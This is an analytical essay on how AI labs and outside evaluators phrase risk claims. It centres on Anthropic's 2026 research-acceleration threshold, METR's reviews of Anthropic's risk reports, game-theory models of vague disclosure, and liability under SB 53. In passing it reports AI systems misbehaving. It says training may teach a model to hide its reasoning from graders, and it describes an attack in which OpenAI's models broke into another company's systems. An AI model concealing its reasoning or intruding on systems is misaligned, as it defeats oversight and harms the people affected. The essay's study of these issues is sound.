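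Anthropic therefore carried out the response tied to the threshold without conceding that the threshold had been crossed. The response is what matters for safety, but the announcement was little use for learning whether Anthropic judges its models well, because calling a judgment subjective and difficult protects the company whatever the facts turn out to be. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has a higher research threshold, which a company would meet with models that could replace its entire research staff or that caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

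### The threshold on research speed

Dramatic acceleration of AI research by AI became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Anthropic worries about it because it would make all the other dangers arrive sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The two baselines are the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

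Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. If the pace is k times the baseline, then

growth in one year = 9^k

At k = 1.3 the growth is about 17 times, and at k = 3 it is 729 times.

This is a good definition by the standards of these policies, since it gives a number, a baseline and a minimum period, but it still leaves a lot to judgment. Anthropic does not name the index that measures overall capabilities, state what share of the doubling AI must account for, or explain how sure it must be of a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the threshold has been met.

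### From "very low" to "not yet"

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. It relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR reviewed this part of the report in May and thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which is the situation the acceleration threshold is for.

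METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating because METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. But it called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and said that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree with the report's conclusion". An updated version of the review, which anticipated some corrections Anthropic planned to make, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

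METR had an advantage over Anthropic because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months by May, and the absence of alarming news was some evidence that its risk was low. A company that has to rate a model before release doesn't have that evidence. Even so, if a rating is correct but poorly argued, readers have little reason to trust the next one.

Anthropic published its second risk report in August, covering the period up to 15 July. It judged that its models had not yet met the acceleration threshold, but SiliconANGLE reports that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, was that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had "not yet" doubled the pace.

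### What the private report added

METR's staff could compare that sentence with a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also acknowledged that the overall speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. The public version included the "not yet" but left out that admission.

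The private report had figures for several leading indicators, measures that should show a change in pace before it appears in the scores of finished models. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures for one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%. In Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.97 would multiply effective computing power by about 76 in a year, against 81 for a full doubling. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that finely. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that the true value is above 2 would then be about 46%, or somewhat lower given Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side. The public sentence was accurate as a best guess, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the call might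 have been.

In its November review, METR agreed that "catastrophic risks from July 15th models were low". It disagreed about the threshold, writing that "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July. "Plausible" is also vague. METR presumably meant a probability under 50% but well above zero, and a number would have been clearer.

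In August, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic explained that a company could cross a danger threshold while the risk stayed low because a doubling of the pace of progress is only a potential early warning. Anthropic most fears a self-reinforcing process that multiplies effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion in a single year. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative example, a thousandfold increase takes a pace only about 3.1 times normal.

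### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as the review. The estimate was for October, three months after the August report's cut-off. Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

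Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. It is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. The table gives METR's figures as Brinsa reports them.

| Speed-up compared with the earlier pace | Estimate | Range | What the range covers |
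|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment of most of the team | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised the team |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI, with other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | none given | 1.1 to 2.9 | Results under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well |

The narrowest range is the least informative of the three because it ignores the choice of which models to include and the assumptions about task difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, though METR described it less formally. Without a stated confidence level, such as 90%, nobody can say how often the true value should fall outside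 the range.

METR was unsure how much of the change would last. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make later progress look faster than it was. A single large jump could also look like a new trend, though the newer unreleased models made it less likely that a jump explained the whole change. Mowshowitz notes that adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9.

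METR was more confident in ruling out one possible cause, faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR called the 80% estimate subjective and very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

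Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, compared the estimate with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Her colleagues' view was about July, so it does not contradict hers. But a twofold speed-up would not be enough on its own to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which is about overall capabilities, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. METR's baseline was the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company had seen without AI's help.

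METR's estimate can be tested against later evidence, unlike "very low". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year. If the new pace continues, it should rise by about 19 points next year. A rise of 11 would mean that progress had slowed again or that METR had mistaken a jump for a trend. Other people's estimates can already be tested this way. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That now looks too low, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3.

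Outsiders can test the result more easily than the reasoning. METR reported that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Testing the estimate against future progress will also depend on Anthropic, because the most useful scores come from models it has not released.

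Precise findings can become less precise when the press reports them. AP (2026) reported the assessment's headline number, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range and the limitation to well-specified tasks.

### The November filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks in a filing for investors, where a misleading statement can create legal liability. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's two publications, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and the performance it expected from later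 models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because a company can expect a doubling that no single model yet shows. It makes sense for the policy to allow for expectations, because benchmark trends are a lagging indicator. By the time they show a faster pace, the research behind it is already over, so a company that waited for them would respond too late.

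Declaring the threshold met in this way was cautious but hard to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic can say it was erring on the side of safety. It could have made the same judgment checkable by publishing the range it expected for AECI at the end of 2027 and naming someone outside the company to confirm the score.

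Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold by pursuing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for threats, and systematically testing its models' alignment. It also wants its own testers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. None of this requires a pause in development. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing these measures and that completing them all would not be enough. After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

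### Should a company follow a threshold it no longer believes in?

The companies have a serious argument for changing their thresholds, since they have to write them before they know what the next models will be like and may pick the wrong thing to measure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay about Anthropic's new policy, accepts that vaguer rules leave more room for motivated reasoning. But it argues that AI changes quickly, and that a company that commits early can end up "bound to things that aren't actually good for safety". It argues for making it hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard.

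Anthropic's early experience gives this some support. Its first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late because its staff were still trying to get the model to perform at its best, and it later lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for one evaluation with tasks it considered better. Following the original rules exactly would have produced worse evidence in both cases.

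Anthropic has also disclosed a great deal that it did not have to, which is partly why its thresholds attract so much criticism. Without the access it gave METR, nobody outside the company would know that the private and public versions of the August report differed. In the same report Anthropic revealed that Model 2 existed. It also disclosed that it had accidentally exposed some of its models' private reasoning to the grading process in training, in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. That may teach a model to hide its thinking. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports but now thinks he was wrong, because he had not expected Anthropic to admit so many mistakes.

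He nevertheless wants companies to honour their thresholds as written, even when they believe a crossing shouldn't count. A company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find reasons why its rule does not apply, and the point of agreeing on a response in advance was to remove that temptation. He does not expect companies to do this. He predicts that if a model crosses a line but seems harmless, they will change the line or find a way to ignore it, and that if a model seems dangerous without crossing the line, they will act as though it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions so far about responding to threats and releasing models.

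Mowshowitz and the essay agree more than they seem to. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he thinks they do so too readily, especially when a release is pending. Outsiders can check the timing. A threshold keeps most of its value if the company changes it before it has results from the next model and publishes its reason. Anthropic's April 2026 clarification of "doubling" comes fairly close to this, since readers had prompted it and Anthropic explained what it had meant. The reuse of LAB-Bench does not, because Anthropic already had the scores for Claude 4 and did not acknowledge the change.

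## Why might a lab or evaluator avoid a checkable claim?

Suppose someone at a lab is drafting the risk section of an evaluation report. They can state the main judgment as a checkable claim that gives the probability of a defined incident within a year, or as a vague rating such as "low". If they give a probability, they get some credit if readers later decide it was right, and the blame if readers decide it was wrong. Readers can never decide whether "low" was right or wrong, so a writer who uses it faces only a few complaints about the wording.

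Let R be the reward for being right, B the blame for being wrong, c the cost of the complaints, and q the chance that readers end up thinking the precise claim was wrong. The expected payoffs are

precise claim: (1 − q) × R − q × B

vague claim: −c

The chance q includes unlucky forecasts as well as bad ones, because many readers will call a sound forecast of 5% wrong if the event happens. The values in the table are invented. Blame starts at 20 times the reward because a lab would lose far more by playing down a danger that then materialised than it could gain from a correct forecast that few people remember.

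| Situation | R | B | c | q | Precise claim | Vague claim | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 10% | −1.1 | −0.1 | Vague |
| Double the reward | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 10% | −0.2 | −0.1 | Vague |
| Half the chance of error | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 5% | −0.05 | −0.1 | Precise, barely |
| A quarter of the blame | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4 | −0.1 | Precise |
| A high cost for vagueness | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | −1.1 | −2 | Precise |

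The vague version is better for the writer whenever q is greater than (R + c) ÷ (R + B). With the starting values, that cut-off is about 5.2%, so even a writer who expects to be right 94% of the time should choose the vague version. Doubling the reward raises the cut-off to about 9.5%, still just below the table's starting 10% chance of error. Reducing the blame for honest mistakes makes the checkable claim the better choice, and so does increasing the penalty for vagueness. But the larger penalty leaves the writer worse off than before, and a lab that is free to publish nothing might do that instead.

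The writer could also publish a very wide range, which is almost never wrong and earns little credit. If q is 1% and R is 0.2, the payoff is about −0.002, which is better than the payoff for the vague version. Under this model, labs should publish wide ranges, but they rarely do so for the danger itself. The model probably omits the harm to a lab on the day of publication. If a lab publishes a range of 0.02% to 2.5%, newspapers will quote the 2.5% whether or not anything ever goes wrong. If that lowers the lab's payoff by one unit, the vague version is better again. Fear of being wrong cannot explain verbal ratings by itself, and fear of alarming people may matter more.

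### Why interested parties speak in categories

Economists have studied a more extreme case, in which nobody can ever check a sender's message. They call this cheap talk, because the sender can say anything without direct penalty or commitment. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's can convey only broad categories.

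Suppose a lab knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and readers initially consider every value equally likely. Readers want to match their caution to the true value, but the lab wants them to be 0.1 less cautious than that. If readers believed exact figures, the lab would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4. Readers would learn to add 0.1, the lab would then subtract 0.2, and the meaning of an exact figure would keep changing.

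The lab can credibly report two categories, "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. Readers respond with caution of 0.35 to "low" and 0.85 to "high", the midpoints of the two categories. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the lab wants caution of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the lab wants caution only 0.05 below the risk, it can credibly report three categories, with boundaries at about 0.53 and 0.87. If that difference is 0.25 or more, the lab can't credibly convey anything about the risk.

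The reassuring category is the widest in both cases. Similarly, Anthropic described all four of its ratings as "low" in February 2026, though this may simply be because the risks were low.

Crawford and Sobel's result implies that a vague claim doesn't fool readers who understand the situation, since they correctly take "low" to mean anything up to 0.7. Vagueness also hurts the lab, because when its risk really is 0.1, it can't get anyone to believe so. A lab with good news should therefore want a way to make an exact claim believable, such as a resolution rule with an independent judge.

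### Experts who only want to look competent

Even an outside evaluator with no wish to make a model look safe may have a reason to slant its findings. In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that experts who care only about seeming well informed generally do not report honestly, and that readers can learn only part of what these experts know.

A simplified example shows why an evaluator might avoid a checkable claim. An incident has a 5% chance of happening. Half of all evaluators have tests that are right 90% of the time about whether it will happen, and the other half have tests that are right 50% of the time. An evaluator that doesn't know which half it belongs to gets a result predicting the incident. Since its tests are right 70% of the time on average, the result raises the chance of an incident from 5% to only about 11%.

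An evaluator that reports the warning will probably look wrong. Readers start with a 50% estimate that the evaluator is good, then raise it to 64% after a correct prediction or lower it to 17% after a wrong one. On average, their estimate ends at about 22% if the evaluator reports the warning and about 59% if it reports that all is well. An evaluator that cares only about its reputation will therefore report that all is well, even after a warning that doubled the risk. Once readers expect this, they learn nothing from a reassuring report. Publishing "11%" instead of "yes" does not help, because readers can work out which test result produced the figure.

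The problem is worst for rare events, where even a good warning is usually a false alarm. But concern for reputation can also make experts less cautious. In a companion paper, *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed contests in which only the best forecaster wins anything. Forecasters in these contests exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else. An evaluator hoping to become known for finding a danger first might do the same. Intelligence analysts, who also build careers on judgments about rare events, face a similar mix of pressures.

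### Why good news does not force everyone to be clear

A well-known economic argument implies that labs would disclose their risks precisely if they could prove them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose five labs have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its figure. If all stay silent, readers assume the average, which is 3, so the labs with risks of 1 and 2 gain by proving their figures. The remaining labs average 4, so the lab with a risk of 3 now gains by proving its figure too. The last two average 4.5, so the lab with a risk of 4 does the same, and readers can infer that the only silent lab has a risk of 5. Economists call this unravelling. It also applies to vague statements, because a sceptical reader who is told "between 1 and 5" assumes 5.

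The argument's assumptions hold much better for test results than for judgments about danger. Readers know that a lab has its test scores, and another team can often rerun the test. But no one can use repeated trials to find the true chance of a catastrophe, and readers don't know whether the lab has a narrower estimate than the one it published. A lab that says only that the risk is "low" may be hiding a bad number or may have no number at all. This difference is consistent with published reports, where statements about tests are much more exact than conclusions about risk.

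Unravelling also requires that disclosure have no drawbacks and that readers assume the worst about whatever is withheld. Disclosure has drawbacks if it gives away dangerous details or trade secrets. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, tested the second condition in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it or stay silent, and the other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more from a high guess and the second from an accurate one. Players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk reports almost never get such feedback.

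Requiring truthful reports did not solve the problem in *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a second experiment by the same three economists. Players could still choose how complicated to make the report of their number, and they chose a complicated one more than half the time. This was profitable because readers made systematic mistakes with complicated reports. An evaluation report that gives dozens of scores without explaining which ones matter could have a similar effect, even if every score is correct.

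Another experiment suggests that banning vague wording can lead to lying. Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters, in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2011), had a leader tell a follower how valuable a shared project was. When the value was middling, the leader had a reason to hide it. Leaders often lied when they had to give an exact value, but used vague messages instead when they were allowed to. They were vague mostly when the value was middling, so a careful follower could have worked out what the vagueness meant, but followers did not seem to notice. This suggests that requiring numbers in AI reports without any means of checking them could replace some vague statements with false ones.

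### What readers do after a miss

The model assumed that a precise claim draws more blame than a vague one when things go wrong. Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested something close to this in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* and found the reverse. In their first experiment, 291 participants read about an erupting volcano. An expert's forecast described lava reaching 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or with both phrases in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

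The expert lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20% likelihood" alone. Adding the number in brackets after the word did not help much, and that version did significantly worse than the number alone. A lab that wants the benefit of a number would apparently do better to put it first than to add it after a verbal rating.

In two more experiments, on floods and forest fires, Jenkins and colleagues addressed the concern that an exact figure would look falsely precise. They found no significant difference in how much credibility the expert lost, whether the estimate was "20%", "15–25%" or "10–30%". An honest writer could therefore give a range without losing more credibility than with an exact figure. These results concern participants' opinions of the expert. The wording had no clear effect on whether they would evacuate and no overall effect on what they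 would pay for insurance.

In all three experiments, though, the unlikely event happened. Two later experiments, with over 850 participants in total, also tested forecasts that came out as expected. A financial adviser told participants that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). The adviser who gave a number kept more credibility when the stock rose, as before, but the one who said "unlikely" was more credible when it didn't. Words seem to point more clearly to one outcome than numbers do, so readers give the forecaster more credit if the forecast comes out as expected and more blame if it doesn't.

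That matters a lot when forecasting rare events, because unlikely events mostly don't happen. In the first of the two experiments, numbers had an advantage of 0.96 standard deviations after a miss, and words had an advantage of 0.80 after a hit. In the second, the figures were 0.80 and 0.46. If these gains are comparable, words do better on average for events with a chance below about 45% by the first experiment's figures, or about 37% by the second's. So words can protect a forecaster's reputation over many forecasts, even though they do the most harm after a miss. A lab that cares mainly about its reputation surviving one terrible outcome should still prefer the number.

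These findings may not carry over to the phrases that labs use most. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, whereas "we cannot rule out" and "plausible" draw attention to its happening, so a reader may be less surprised when it does. Jenkins and colleagues expected speakers to lose less credibility with positive phrases such as "a chance" than with "unlikely", but they did not test any positive phrases. If they are right, "cannot rule out" may protect a lab's credibility best. Their participants were also judging a scientist with nothing to sell, and readers might be harsher on a company that had profited from releasing the model.

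### What labs stand to lose

A lab has commercial reasons to avoid publishing a numerical risk estimate, even if it is certain the number is right. Suppose one lab reports a 2% chance of a serious incident, and a rival whose true risk is 4% describes its risk as "low". A customer comparing the two reports may well pick the rival. A lab would lose much less by publishing a figure if every lab had to, so a lab that withholds one may only be unwilling to go first.

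A lab's own policy can also discourage clear statements. A lab that reports being just past a threshold has to respond, perhaps by delaying a release or paying for stronger safeguards, while one that reports being some way short of it does not. Labs therefore gain the most from ambiguity when they are close to the threshold, which is also when readers most need to know their estimate. Outsiders can use precise figures too. A stated 2% chance of catastrophe would help a legislator argue for stricter rules, and a competitor could learn something from exact figures on how fast AI is speeding up a lab's research.

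Some incentives favour clarity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify a company's safeguards, and would adopt AI with more confidence if they had them. A lab with strong safeguards could therefore win customers by having them verified. High scores on tests of dangerous capabilities can also be good advertising, since a model that finds software flaws is valuable to the people who fix them. A lab can then gain from publishing an exact score while staying vague about how much the model could help attackers.

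Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Audit Cards* that companies under evaluation, in AI and elsewhere, have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how auditors report them. Their evidence comes from studies of other industries, so it is a reason to look for the same behaviour in AI but doesn't prove that it happens there.

### What evaluators depend on

An outside evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to see unreleased models, internal data and staff, although it does not lose sales when it calls a model dangerous. Brundage and colleagues report that labs usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs "can substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of the results. Some of these authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the arrangements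 first-hand, but their organisations would also gain from a larger market for audits.

Suppose next year's access is worth 5 to an evaluator, in the units of the model above, and one definite, unflattering claim raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is 1, which cancels the reward for being right. The risk exists even if the claim is correct, and may be greater if it is. Vague criticism puts access at less risk. A right to veto publication gives the lab more direct influence, because the evaluator may soften a sentence to get the rest of the report published.

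Payment can create the same dependence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with labs, and recommend standard terms to stop labs from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also call for waiting periods when people move between labs and auditors. A government body such as AISI doesn't need a lab's money, but it still depends on labs to provide models before release.

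Readers usually cannot tell how much these incentives shaped a given report's wording, because evaluators disclose little about the terms they worked under. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it disclosed different aspects of the evaluation. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. All seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and AISI scored zero on integrity. The study graded only what the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean that anyone behaved badly.

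An evaluator may also have an honest reason to be vague. If it sees only what a lab chooses to show it, it may not have enough evidence for a narrow estimate. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much assurance they offer, and place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels, where the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the top level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

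METR's relations with companies have affected which unflattering claims it published, but they have not silenced it. Anthropic still let METR read the private version of the August report after METR had openly criticised the February one. This is one case, involving a well-known evaluator and an unusually open lab, so it doesn't show what would happen to a smaller organisation with less public support.

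### Liability for false statements

Laws could change these incentives by penalizing some statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the most direct attempt. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which contains the act's main duties, bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

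The exception appears to favour checkable claims. A lab that published a probability, kept a record of its reasoning and turned out to be unlucky should be safe, so the law adds little blame for an honest miss. The word "misleading" may also cover some vague statements. A lab that publicly calls a risk low while privately estimating that it is high has a problem, even if nobody can say exactly what "low" means. Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research was a much more borderline case, because the private version gave the same best guess and added only that the true figure might be higher.

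That section doesn't require labs to state a probability, though. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but a verbal rating seems to be enough. A lawyer who wants to avoid a false statement will usually prefer "low" to "0.5%", because a prosecutor would first have to establish what "low" meant. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the amount of detail in company frameworks among the choices California still has to make, so officials could still ask for more detail.

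Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the law's ban on false statements would discourage labs from discussing catastrophe at all. One thought the penalty was a net benefit so long as labs had to say something detailed about the risk. Another noted that labs already had reasons to avoid the topic, and someone replied that an incentive can always get stronger. The first commenter's condition seems right, because a penalty for false statements works much better when labs must also make definite ones.

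The penalty is small in any case. Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, applies it only to large developers, and lets only the state's Attorney General sue. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Large developers make at least $500 million a year, so a single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue. They may have more to fear from being caught. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can now report a large developer to the authorities over false statements about its safety framework, and employees are most likely to know when private and public accounts differ.

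SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so courts have had little time to decide what counts as misleading or reasonable. The law also did not cover the attack that summer in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). California sued OpenAI on other grounds on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

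The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a nuisance statute in its caption, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could include SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. No court has ruled on these claims.

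The case shows that statements about what a company does are easier to attack than statements about what it believes will happen. A promise to monitor tests can be disproved with logs, while a rating of "very low" is a belief about the future. If the suit succeeds, labs may describe their safeguards more carefully without being any clearer about likelihood. But vague wording does not always prevent a lawsuit, since OpenAI was sued despite using imprecise words like "robust" and "secure".

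Federal securities law also creates incentives both for and against checkable claims, with much more money at stake. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a listed company's forward-looking statements if the company labels them and adds meaningful warnings, or if a plaintiff cannot prove that the company knew they were false. This seems to make firms more willing to forecast. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in a 2001 study that high-technology firms issued more sales and earnings forecasts in the year after the act passed. The model predicts this increase when firms are blamed less for honest mistakes, although sales forecasts, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, are checked within months.

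The act does not protect statements in an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its autumn 2026 filing. Other doctrines still applied. Courts dismiss legal claims over general optimism, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. This gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. The Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision gives vague statements less protection. A sincere opinion in an offering document isn't false merely because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

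Courts also object when a company warns that something "may" happen after it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over filings that reported no material change in its risks. The investors alleged that executives already knew of a security flaw at the time. Alphabet later settled for $350 million, 350 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Anthropic made this type of correction in November 2026, when it added to its warning about unnoticed acceleration that this had happened before. The legal risk may have prompted the change, although METR's work was under way at the same time. Securities law can thus lead companies to disclose awkward facts about the past, but it gives them little reason to put a probability on a future catastrophe, since a long list of warnings is legally safer.

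### Innocent explanations

Writers may use vague wording because they are uncertain. Staufer and colleagues describe the science of evaluating AI as "nascent" and note that results can depend heavily on how testers design and frame the evaluations. A lab that cannot tell whether a score reflects its model or its test has good reason to be cautious about estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Vague wording may also be partly habit. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, so even writers with nothing to hide would often write "unlikely" instead of a number.

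Publishing some details would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny of labs, accept that many facts about safety and security are legitimately confidential. SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

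These explanations justify some omissions much better than others. Immature science is a good reason to give a wide range and low confidence, but a writer can still define the event and set a date. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the questions in a biology test, but publishing the score at which a lab would change its mind is seldom dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accepts that some of the labs' unexplained choices may be justified, but says it "should be easy" for labs to explain how they interpret their results. It is probably harder than that, because a lab's staff may disagree, but it doesn't require a breakthrough in the science of testing.

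The explanations also make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Evidence | If writers are honestly unsure | If secrecy is the reason | If vagueness is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff give private estimates | Ranges are wide | Ranges may be narrow | Ranges are narrower or more alarming than the public wording suggests |
| Results are good for some risks and bad for others | Wording is equally vague | Vagueness depends on how sensitive the subject is | Wording is vaguer for bad news |
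| A release or share sale approaches, with the same test results | No change | No change | Wording becomes vaguer |
| A confidential panel sees everything | The panel is also unsure | The lab gives the panel definite claims | The lab stays vague or resists the panel |

No single row would settle the question. For example, bad news is often more sensitive than good news, so a study would have to compare topics that are about equally dangerous to discuss.

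The best available evidence is limited to one sentence in one report. Anthropic's private August report included a central estimate that the public one lacked. Anthropic already had the estimate, so ignorance can't explain the omission. Secrecy might explain why it withheld the underlying data, but is a weaker reason for leaving out a sentence admitting that the threshold might already have been crossed.

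*Audit Cards* scored reports on how much they disclosed, which allows a rough comparison between labs and outside evaluators. The seven outside reports average just under 1 across all categories, and the 13 from developers average about 0.8. The gap is wider for limitations, at 1.7 against 1.1. Commercial pressure could explain these gaps by making labs less frank, but outside evaluators also specialise in testing, and a developer's report has many other subjects to cover. The study did not look into the causes.

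Nobody appears to have run any of the tests in the table on a proper sample of AI evaluation reports. The first would take little effort. Before each report, a lab could ask the staff who did the testing for their own probabilities, deposit those figures with an outside body, and promise not to publish them for two years. Comparing the figures with the published wording would show whether the staff could honestly have said something more precise than "very low".

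## What do the rules for intelligence analysts require, and do they work?

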